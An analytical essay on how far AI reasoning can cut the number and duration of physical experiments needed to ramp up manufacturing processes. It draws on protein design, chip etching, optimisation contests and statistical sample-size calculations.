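General relativity is a good example for people who believe reasoning can replace experiments, because its central equation fits on one line and applies everywhere. A physicist can therefore use measurements of Mercury to learn something about starlight and satellite clocks. A manufacturing recipe also depends on particulars that even a perfect theorist could not deduce, such as how much iron is in a particular batch of a supplier's powder.

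Yudkowsky himself notes in *That Alien Message* that a bit of data carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. Here, records of earlier deliveries may suggest a likely range for the iron content, but if the process works only in part of that range, someone has to analyse the powder.

In chipmaking, knowing a machine's settings may not be enough to predict exactly how deep it will etch a particular wafer. Factories etch patterns into silicon with a plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a sealed chamber. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) describes data from fewer than 100 such runs, all with the same etching target. Operators processed the wafers in groups of ten without cleaning the chamber in between, and the results drifted from one wafer to the next as the chamber's condition changed. The settings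 don't fully determine the state of the plasma either, so engineers also monitor the light it gives off.

But many particulars are cheap to measure, and better reasoning could help most with these. If an AI knew how iron affected the coating, the plant could analyse a spoonful of powder and calculate the right setting without running a trial batch. At Y-12, a superintelligence might have asked for a chemical comparison of old and new Fogbank before full production began, and noticed the missing impurity. It would still have needed the comparison, but it could have avoided months of failed batches.

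This difference between laws and particulars also makes AI's success in other fields a poor guide to how well it will do in factories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world. A manufacturing recipe can't be checked on paper the way a mathematical proof can, because whether it works also depends on details of the factory that the recipe leaves out.

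### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best evidence that AI can replace some measurements with predictions. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists used to need long and expensive experiments to find the shape of each one. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of those molecules. According to *Structural biology*, a public database now holds about 200 million predicted structures. In 2008, Kelly quoted a forecast that AI would solve a protein-folding problem in a few hours as an example of thinkism, but that part of the forecast now looks much more plausible.

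But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known protein structures rather than having it work out shapes from the laws of physics. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held more than 170,000 found by experiment. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* gives an estimate of about $19 billion for redoing all the experiments behind the archive. AlphaFold has made over 1,000 predictions for every measured structure, which supports the claim that existing data held a lot of unextracted information. Its success also shows how many experiments may be needed before a model can make such predictions.

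Its predictions are worse where the data are thin. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* gives the examples of antibodies, which vary greatly, and orphan proteins, which have no known relatives. The same problem affects predictions of how strongly a protein will bind to a possible drug. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes a structural biologist as saying there were "astonishingly little data" on this. Drug companies and universities have responded by making more measurements. One project, OpenBind, hopes laboratories will eventually determine half a million structures of proteins bound to small molecules, partly so that AI can learn from them.

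AI can now do more with the data it has. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its Claude models had designed proteins to bind to 16 targets, spending one or two days on each and submitting 30 designs per target. Outside laboratories made and tested every design. They got clear results for 15 targets and found at least one working binder for 14 of them. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reported evidence of binding across five targets, with designs its models produced by reasoning and writing code.

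Without a laboratory, Anthropic's models narrowed the roughly 10<sup>78</sup> possible sequences for a chain of 60 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to 30. The researchers had written the working knowledge of such a project into the instructions, and the models used existing protein-design software. Laboratories still had to find out which of the 30 worked. In a factory, 30 tests might be quick and cheap if they are small, but they might take two and a half years if each needs a month on a production line.

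Manufacturing also has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Companies keep their process data private, and a result from one machine may not hold on another. An AI trained on full records of the ingredients and coating behavior of 170,000 battery slurries might predict very well how a new slurry would coat, but somebody would first have to collect those records.

### Ten settings at three levels

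Theory can make many experiments unnecessary even when it can't give the answer. Suppose a coating process has ten settings, such as temperature and line speed, and each can be low, medium or high. There are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible recipes, and testing them all at two runs a day would take about 81 years.

Suppose the effects of the settings simply add up, so that a hotter dryer changes the result by the same amount whatever the line speed. The engineers then need one number for the result with every setting at low, and two more for each setting, for the changes from low to medium and from low to high. That makes 1 + (10 × 2) = 21 numbers, which they could find in 21 runs if there were no process noise. They could then calculate the result of any of the 59,049 recipes.

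If settings also affect each other in pairs, the engineers need four more numbers for each pair, one for each combination of medium or high in the two settings. Ten settings make 45 pairs, so the total is 21 + (45 × 4) = 201.

| What the engineers assume | Numbers to find | Time at two runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Effects simply add | 21 | 11 days |
| Effects add, and three known pairs interact | 33 | 17 days |
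| Any pair may interact | 201 | 101 days |
| Any pair or group of three may interact | 1,161 | 1.6 years |
| Every recipe may behave in its own way | 59,049 | 81 years |

Good theory could reduce the number of runs a plant needs, moving it several rows up this table. A chemist may know that temperature and line speed interact, because together they determine how much heat the coating receives, and that neither interacts with the speed of the cutting machine. If the chemist can narrow the 45 possible pairs to three, the work falls from 201 runs to 33. A superintelligence that knew all published chemistry would probably do this much better than any person.

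But it would have to check that the effects of the settings add. Suppose the yield is 70 percent at the starting settings, 75 percent with a hotter dryer and 74 percent with a thinner coating. If the effects add, making both changes should give 79 percent. But a thin coating might crack in a hot dryer and give 50 percent. Engineers who changed one setting at a time would never see this. They would have 21 results from which to estimate 21 numbers, so the fit would be perfect whether or not the effects add.

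The easiest check is to run the recipe that the calculation picks as best. If it does about as well as predicted, it may not matter whether the assumption fails elsewhere. If it does much worse, the engineers know that some factors interact, but they need more runs to find out which of the 45 pairs is responsible.

### Simulating a chip process

Physics-based simulators work in a similar way, since they replace a large table of results with equations and a few unknown numbers. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, tested one on a method of cutting deep trenches in silicon. The method alternates a gas that eats into the silicon with one that protects the trench walls. The simulator follows the particles that reach the wafer. The researchers couldn't tell from the machine's settings how many get there, so they treated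 these amounts, at different stages of the process, as eight unknown numbers.

With generic values for the eight numbers, the simulator got the trench depths wrong by 82 to 85 percent. The researchers then adjusted the numbers to fit about a dozen measured trenches for each of two recipes, with a language model suggesting some of the values to try. On trenches it hadn't been fitted to, the simulator was now wrong by 2.5 percent for one recipe and 0.8 percent for the other. For the first recipe, they also varied the number of measurements. The average error in depth fell from over four micrometres with six measurements to about 0.6 with ten, and further measurements helped only slightly.

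This seems a fairly strong case for combining theory with a small number of experiments, but the test was easier than it looks. The new trenches came from the same two recipes used to fit the simulator and differed only in the width of the opening and the number of cycles. For the first recipe, straight lines drawn through the measurements used for fitting, one line for each number of cycles, predict the new depths with an average error of about 1.7 percent. That is slightly better than the simulator, so most of the accuracy came from the measurements. A simulator ought to be more useful for a recipe that nobody has run, but Jia and colleagues fitted each recipe separately and didn't test that.

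Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, expect simulation and learned models to replace a growing share of the wafers chipmakers now use for experiments. They also warn that a model may work in one factory and not in another, and that models often do well within the range of their data but fail outside it. A new process almost by definition falls outside that range.

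Searching a simulator for the best recipe also tends to select recipes that the simulator overrates, a problem related to Goodhart's law. Suppose all 59,049 recipes are equally good, and the simulator's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best-looking recipe will then appear about 8.5 points better than average by luck. A faster AI that searched more recipes would find even larger overestimates. Running the chosen recipe a few times would reveal the error, which costs far less than testing thousands of recipes but still requires a real machine.

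Wang and colleagues would keep real wafers for such checks and for correcting the models. But they point out that a plant that runs fewer wafers takes longer to notice when its equipment has drifted and its model has become inaccurate.

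## How many experiments remain and how long they take

After a plant's staff have read the records, questioned the veterans and done every useful calculation, they still have things to measure. How long that takes depends on how many rounds of experiments they need, how long each round lasts and how many tests fit into one. AI could help with all three, but the savings differ. Choosing better experiments saves materials and usually time. Faster processing or measurement shortens each round without reducing the number of tests. Running more tests at once doesn't save materials, and it saves time only if the staff would otherwise have run those tests one after another.

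### A contest to find an etching recipe

Much of the evidence about choosing experiments comes from simulated processes, because repeating a real one hundreds of times would cost too much. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms at Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose values for 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, and a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements.

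A player finished when one recipe met all the measurement targets. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 regardless of size. The researchers estimated that a recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 percent chance of success.

Three senior engineers, each with more than seven years' experience, played against three juniors with less than a year. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, and the seniors spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The engineers submitted about four recipes per batch, and at that rate $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 batches. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. All of them improved quickly at first and then struggled to get every measurement right at once.

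The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough model to the results so far and estimates how uncertain its prediction is for each untested recipe. It then picks the next test by weighing a good predicted result against the chance of learning something. The researchers tried three versions, none of which included prior information about etching, and ran each 100 times. Each run began with 32 random recipes and then tested one recipe at a time. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than the best engineer spent. The researchers let one run continue past that cost, and it reached the target at $739,000.

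Combining the engineer and the algorithm worked much better. The best engineer started the search, then gave the algorithm the results and a narrower range for each setting. If the engineer stopped very early, the total cost was usually higher than if the engineer had worked alone. At the best handover point, the best algorithm brought the median total cost to $52,000, about half what the engineer spent alone. Handing over later raised the cost again, because the engineer was paying for extra tests that did little to help the algorithm.

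The engineer's know-how seems to have included knowing which tests to skip. No engineer could have named the winning recipe in advance, so it was an experimental unknown, but the experienced ones knew that large regions weren't worth trying. Within the engineer's narrower ranges, a random recipe had a 0.27 percent chance of success, about 90 times the original figure. That improvement equals about 6.5 bits of information, the same as halving the list of possible recipes more than six times. The estimate is rough because the original figure rests on about one success in 35,000 trials, and because the engineer may have learned some of the ranges during the game.

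The contest measured cost but not time, which favoured the algorithms. At one recipe per batch, $20,000 pays for ten rounds. An engineer who submits four recipes per batch spends the same amount in four rounds. If each batch takes a week to process, the cheaper method could easily take longer.

The simulator also had very little process noise. Kanarik and colleagues chose a simulation partly because differences between real wafers, machines and measurements would have made the results hard to interpret. And the task covered only one step, whereas making a chip takes hundreds.

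### Language models as experimenters

The algorithms in the contest started with no information about chemistry. A language model is trained on a large amount of text about chemistry, so it might supply some of the early guidance that the engineer gave.

Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this on a simpler simulated process, atomic layer deposition, which builds a film about one layer of atoms at a time by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. Each exposure must last long enough for the surface to fill up, but longer exposures waste time. The prompt explained this principle, and agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models had to find good exposure times for five processes. They used 5 to 26 tests on average, depending on the process, the model and the starting guess.

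The starting guess mattered a lot. For the slowest process, GPT-5 needed an average of eight tests when it started from exposures of two seconds and 18 when it started from 0.2 seconds. With the shorter starting exposure, it also often stopped too soon, with the film growing at an average of 86 percent of its full rate. An engineer who had run similar processes could have suggested the better starting point. The agents also had only two settings to adjust, compared with 11 in the etching contest.

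*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) describes an AI method that found correct chip recipes more efficiently than either engineers or Lam Research's combination of engineer and algorithm. Bayesian optimisation without human help failed to find a correct recipe under the same conditions, and it had mostly failed in the earlier contest too.

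Prior knowledge can make a model look better at experimenting than it is. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 search for the highest point of several mathematical functions, using 120 evaluations for each. It beat Bayesian optimisation on most of them. But these standard test functions appear in many publications, and Opus 5 recognised some from the results and recalled where their peaks were. When the researchers disguised the functions by stretching and flipping them, it did worse, especially on those with more variables. Nobody has published the best settings for a new manufacturing process, so the results on disguised functions are probably a better guide to how well a model would find them.

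The same researchers also asked the models to design molecules with particular properties, a task where chemical knowledge should help. A computer program scored each molecule, and the models could have 210 molecules scored, compared with 10,000 in the original test. Opus 5 had an average score of 0.596, about the same as a specialist model trained on drug-like molecules (0.590). A system that put more software around a language model scored 0.738. General knowledge of chemistry can evidently replace a lot of trial and error, but good search software still improves the results.

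A model's final score may not show how many tests it needed. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models 30 attempts at each of 55 optimisation tasks. On 25 of the tasks, the model with the best final result was not the one that had searched most efficiently. Search efficiency would matter at least as much as the final result to a manufacturer that pays for every test.

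Bayesian optimisation tunes only the settings someone has already listed, and language models may also help with this limitation. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent for lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern with light. The printed shapes come out slightly distorted, so engineers write rules for correcting the pattern in advance. The agent examines where the errors are and writes new rules, using ten evaluations by commercial software in each case. In a battery plant, an agent with the same freedom could propose measuring humidity even if nobody had listed it.

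### Claude against expert researchers

The most direct comparison between AI and people at choosing experiments is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which set eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or AI model taking the test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

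The researchers recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, where twice as efficient means reaching the same score with half the processor time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly because the experts were paid for their time.

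This is impressive, but all the experiments were computations, so nobody had to wait for a coating to dry or a machine to become free. Scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Yield is a clear measure of success for a factory, but measuring it can take weeks, and the result varies from batch to batch.

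The models found their solutions mostly by tuning and combining known methods. Among 540 AI submissions, the researchers found none with a component new to the literature. The lack of novelty may matter less in a factory than in research, because much of a production ramp consists of finding good settings for a known type of process.

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The simplest prediction is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' error was about halfway between the error of that prediction and the minimum error possible given random variation.

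More thinking between experiments may help too. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, it often wrote down a numerical prediction for each experiment and the conditions for stopping it early. They estimated that this made the model 1.38 times as efficient, but the plausible range is 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved at all. An AI would have plenty of time to do this while a chip factory waits weeks for a batch.

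### How noise sets the number of runs

Even a well-chosen test may need many repetitions because of process noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of results across runs with the same settings, and Δ the improvement the engineers hope to detect. If they make *n* runs with the old setting and *n* with the new one, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

By a common convention, engineers accept a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of seeing one that large, the true improvement has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

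*n* ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

for each setting. The multiplier is 15.7 before rounding. The earlier battery examples required a difference of only two standard errors, which takes about half as many runs but would miss a real improvement nearly half the time.

If the yield varies between runs by 5 percentage points, detecting a 1-point gain between two settings takes about 390 runs at each setting. At two runs a day, that is about 13 months of testing. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs at each setting, or 16 days.

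This makes the first improvements in a ramp much easier to confirm than the later ones. A plant with a yield of 40 percent may have several 5-point gains to find, while a plant at 96 percent has none. An AI that identified the most promising changes could raise the yield quickly at first, but it would need far more data to confirm the small gains near the end, unless the process had become steadier by then.

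Better instruments can reduce σ. Suppose the true yield varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement error adds a standard deviation of 4 points. The variances add, so the measured yield has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. A perfect instrument would bring this down to 3, and detecting a 1-point gain would then take about 140 runs with each setting instead of 390.

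Reasoning alone doesn't reduce σ. An AI might suspect that damp air makes the yield vary, but the yield won't become steadier until someone installs a dehumidifier. But the AI can plan experiments so that noise affects the results less. If batches differ a lot but samples within a batch are similar, engineers can split every batch between the old setting and the new one and compare the two halves, which largely cancels the differences between batches.

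Engineers can also test several changes in the same runs. Testing five changes separately against a shared group of unchanged runs would take six groups of about 390, or roughly 2,350 runs. If each change is instead present in half of the runs, in balanced combinations, about 780 runs are enough to test all five, because every run provides evidence about every change. This again assumes that the effects simply add.

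Current models don't always account for noise adequately. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On a noisy production line, this could lead a plant to adopt a change that only seemed to help by chance. Telling the model to measure the noise first may be an easy fix.

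### Testing hundreds of designs at once

Laboratories can test many proteins at the same time, so AI doesn't need to get most of them right. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 proteins OpenAI designed with GPT-6.2 bound, or 10.9 percent, with at least one success for each of the five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 percent, though the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

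Anthropic's similar test of Claude had a higher success rate. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49 percent bound. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs succeeded, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

If every design had an independent 10.9 percent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 27 percent, it would need only ten. The laboratory could test either number in one round, so the higher success rate would save materials but not much time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because some targets are harder than others. All of Claude's designs for one target failed, and testing a few more of the same kind might not have helped.

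According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects of this kind tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find proteins that bound, while recent methods need to test only tens or hundreds. As with AlphaFold, models that had learned from enough data replaced many physical tests.

The OpenAI results also suggest that modifying something that works is easier than starting from scratch. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding parts of six existing antibody fragments, 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 percent) bound. The chipmaker called Multiplex sought a similar advantage by reusing most of its process steps.

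In an automated laboratory, AI can choose the tests and robots can carry them out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 in this way to improve a method of making proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, only two of the 480 plates (trays of small wells that hold separate reactions) that GPT-5 designed had fundamental design flaws. GPT-5 found that an inexpensive buffer had a surprisingly large effect on the amount of protein, and that phosphate had to stay within a narrow range of concentration and acidity.

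GPT-5 also used its knowledge of chemistry to suggest more than 20 extra ingredients. Several ended up in the best mixtures, but the laboratory had to run experiments to find out which were worth keeping.

A factory can rarely test on this scale. It can't run 100 coating lines at once, and experiments on miniature equipment may not predict what happens on a real line, as the steel-wire maker Bekaert found. Robots will help most with properties that can be measured reliably in a small sample, such as the composition of a powder. It is harder to learn from a drop of liquid how the powder will flow through a wide coating head at full speed.

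### When one test has to wait for another

Two tests can run at the same time if the result of one wouldn't affect the choice of the other. For example, suppose engineers know that a coating cracks above some drying temperature within a 100-degree range, and they want to find that temperature to within one degree. If they can run only one test per round, they should test the middle of the remaining range each time, which takes up to seven rounds. If they can run nine at once, they need only two rounds, the first with tests ten degrees apart and the second with tests one degree apart within the interval where the cracking starts.

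| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests | Time if a round takes 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 84 weeks |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 36 weeks |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 24 weeks |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 12 weeks |

An AI that knew nothing else about the coating would need at least seven rounds of one test to guarantee an answer, because each pass/fail result gives at most one bit of information. An ordinary engineer who could run nine tests at once would finish in less than a third of the time. If the AI could first use chemical theory to narrow the range to ten degrees, it would need four rounds of one test, or one round of nine.

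Extra testing capacity helps less when there are too many combinations to cover. In the earlier example of ten settings with three levels each, a round of 100 recipes would cover fewer than one in 500 of the possible combinations, so the engineers would need to use the results of each round to choose the recipes for the next. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that in computer experiments, more processors allow more experiments per round, but only more time allows more rounds of learning from the results.

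A good experimenter can still group some tests without losing much. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Opus 5 usually did slightly worse when it had to choose four points at a time instead of one, but grouping cut the number of rounds from 120 to 30. On one undisguised three-variable function with a peak of about 3.86, it still came within 0.002 of the peak on average. In the deposition task, the o3 agent used an average of 26 tests for its hardest process but only eight rounds, because it often requested several tests at once.

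Some tests have to wait for others for physical reasons. Engineers can't finish tuning a dryer until they have settled the thickness of the coating it dries. One fault can also hide another. If the coating peels off before it reaches the cutter, engineers can't learn how it cuts until they fix the peeling. An AI might predict that cutting will cause trouble and test it separately on a sample made some other way, but the result may not hold for the real coating.

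Equipment is another limit. At Supreme, tests that could in principle have run at the same time had to wait their turn, and buying more machines would have helped.

### A timetable for twelve rounds

A hypothetical chip factory needs twelve rounds of experiments, one after another, to reach a good yield on a new process. Each round takes ten weeks to process the wafers and two weeks to analyse the results and choose the next tests. The programme takes 144 weeks, or nearly three years. The table adds one improvement at a time.

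| Improvement | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 × (10 + 2) | 144 weeks |
| Instant analysis | 12 × 10 | 120 weeks |
| Half as many rounds | 6 × 10 | 60 weeks |
| Shorter tests in three of the six rounds | (3 × 10) + (3 × 2) | 36 weeks |

If an AI does the same analysis instantly, the plant saves only 24 weeks, because the remaining 120 weeks are processing time. This is a simple example of what Amodei meant by the speed of the outside world limiting an intelligent system. The AI can save another 60 weeks if it chooses better tests and avoids six rounds.

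Halving the number of rounds is an assumption. Opus 5.5 did somewhat better than that in *TasteVal*, if rounds fall in proportion to processor time. At the bottom of the plausible range, though, an AI would reduce 12 rounds only to about 10.4, so the factory would need 11 rounds, or 110 weeks with instant analysis. In the etching contest, the cost of finding a recipe fell by half, but the number of rounds may not have. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent comparison on a complete physical process.

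Ten weeks is a plausible processing time for a complex chip. A wafer that goes through 600 steps, averaging three hours each including the wait for a machine, takes nearly 11 weeks. This is consistent with Bohn and Lapré's figure of more than a month for a typical round. If processing took five weeks instead, the four totals would fall to 84, 60, 30 and 21 weeks, and instant analysis would save a larger share of the time.

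The shorter tests in the last row are possible because engineers don't always need a finished chip. To improve an etching step, they can remove the wafer right after that step, cut it open and measure the hole under a microscope. An AI could help by working out which questions engineers can answer with these tests and which early measurements predict the final yield. But a hole that looks perfect may still cause trouble 200 steps later, as the purer ingredient did with Fogbank, so engineers still need some full-length rounds to check that the early measurements are reliable.

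The factory could also start new batches before the earlier ones finish. If it started one every two weeks, four more batches would be under way by the time the first came out. The engineers would get more data per month, but they would have to choose the tests for those four batches before seeing any results. Overlapping batches would work best for questions the engineers already knew they had to answer, such as how much the yield varies between identical runs.

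Any programme that saves rounds by running fewer wafers also has to allow for noise. If a change raises the yield by 5 points and the yield varies by 5 points from wafer to wafer, a 32-wafer round has a good chance of showing the effect. If the change raises the yield by only 1 point, the same round probably won't show it, and the engineers will need either about 780 wafers or a steadier process.

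Even if an AI worked out a good recipe before the first wafer entered the factory, confirming it would take one round of processing, which lasts ten weeks.
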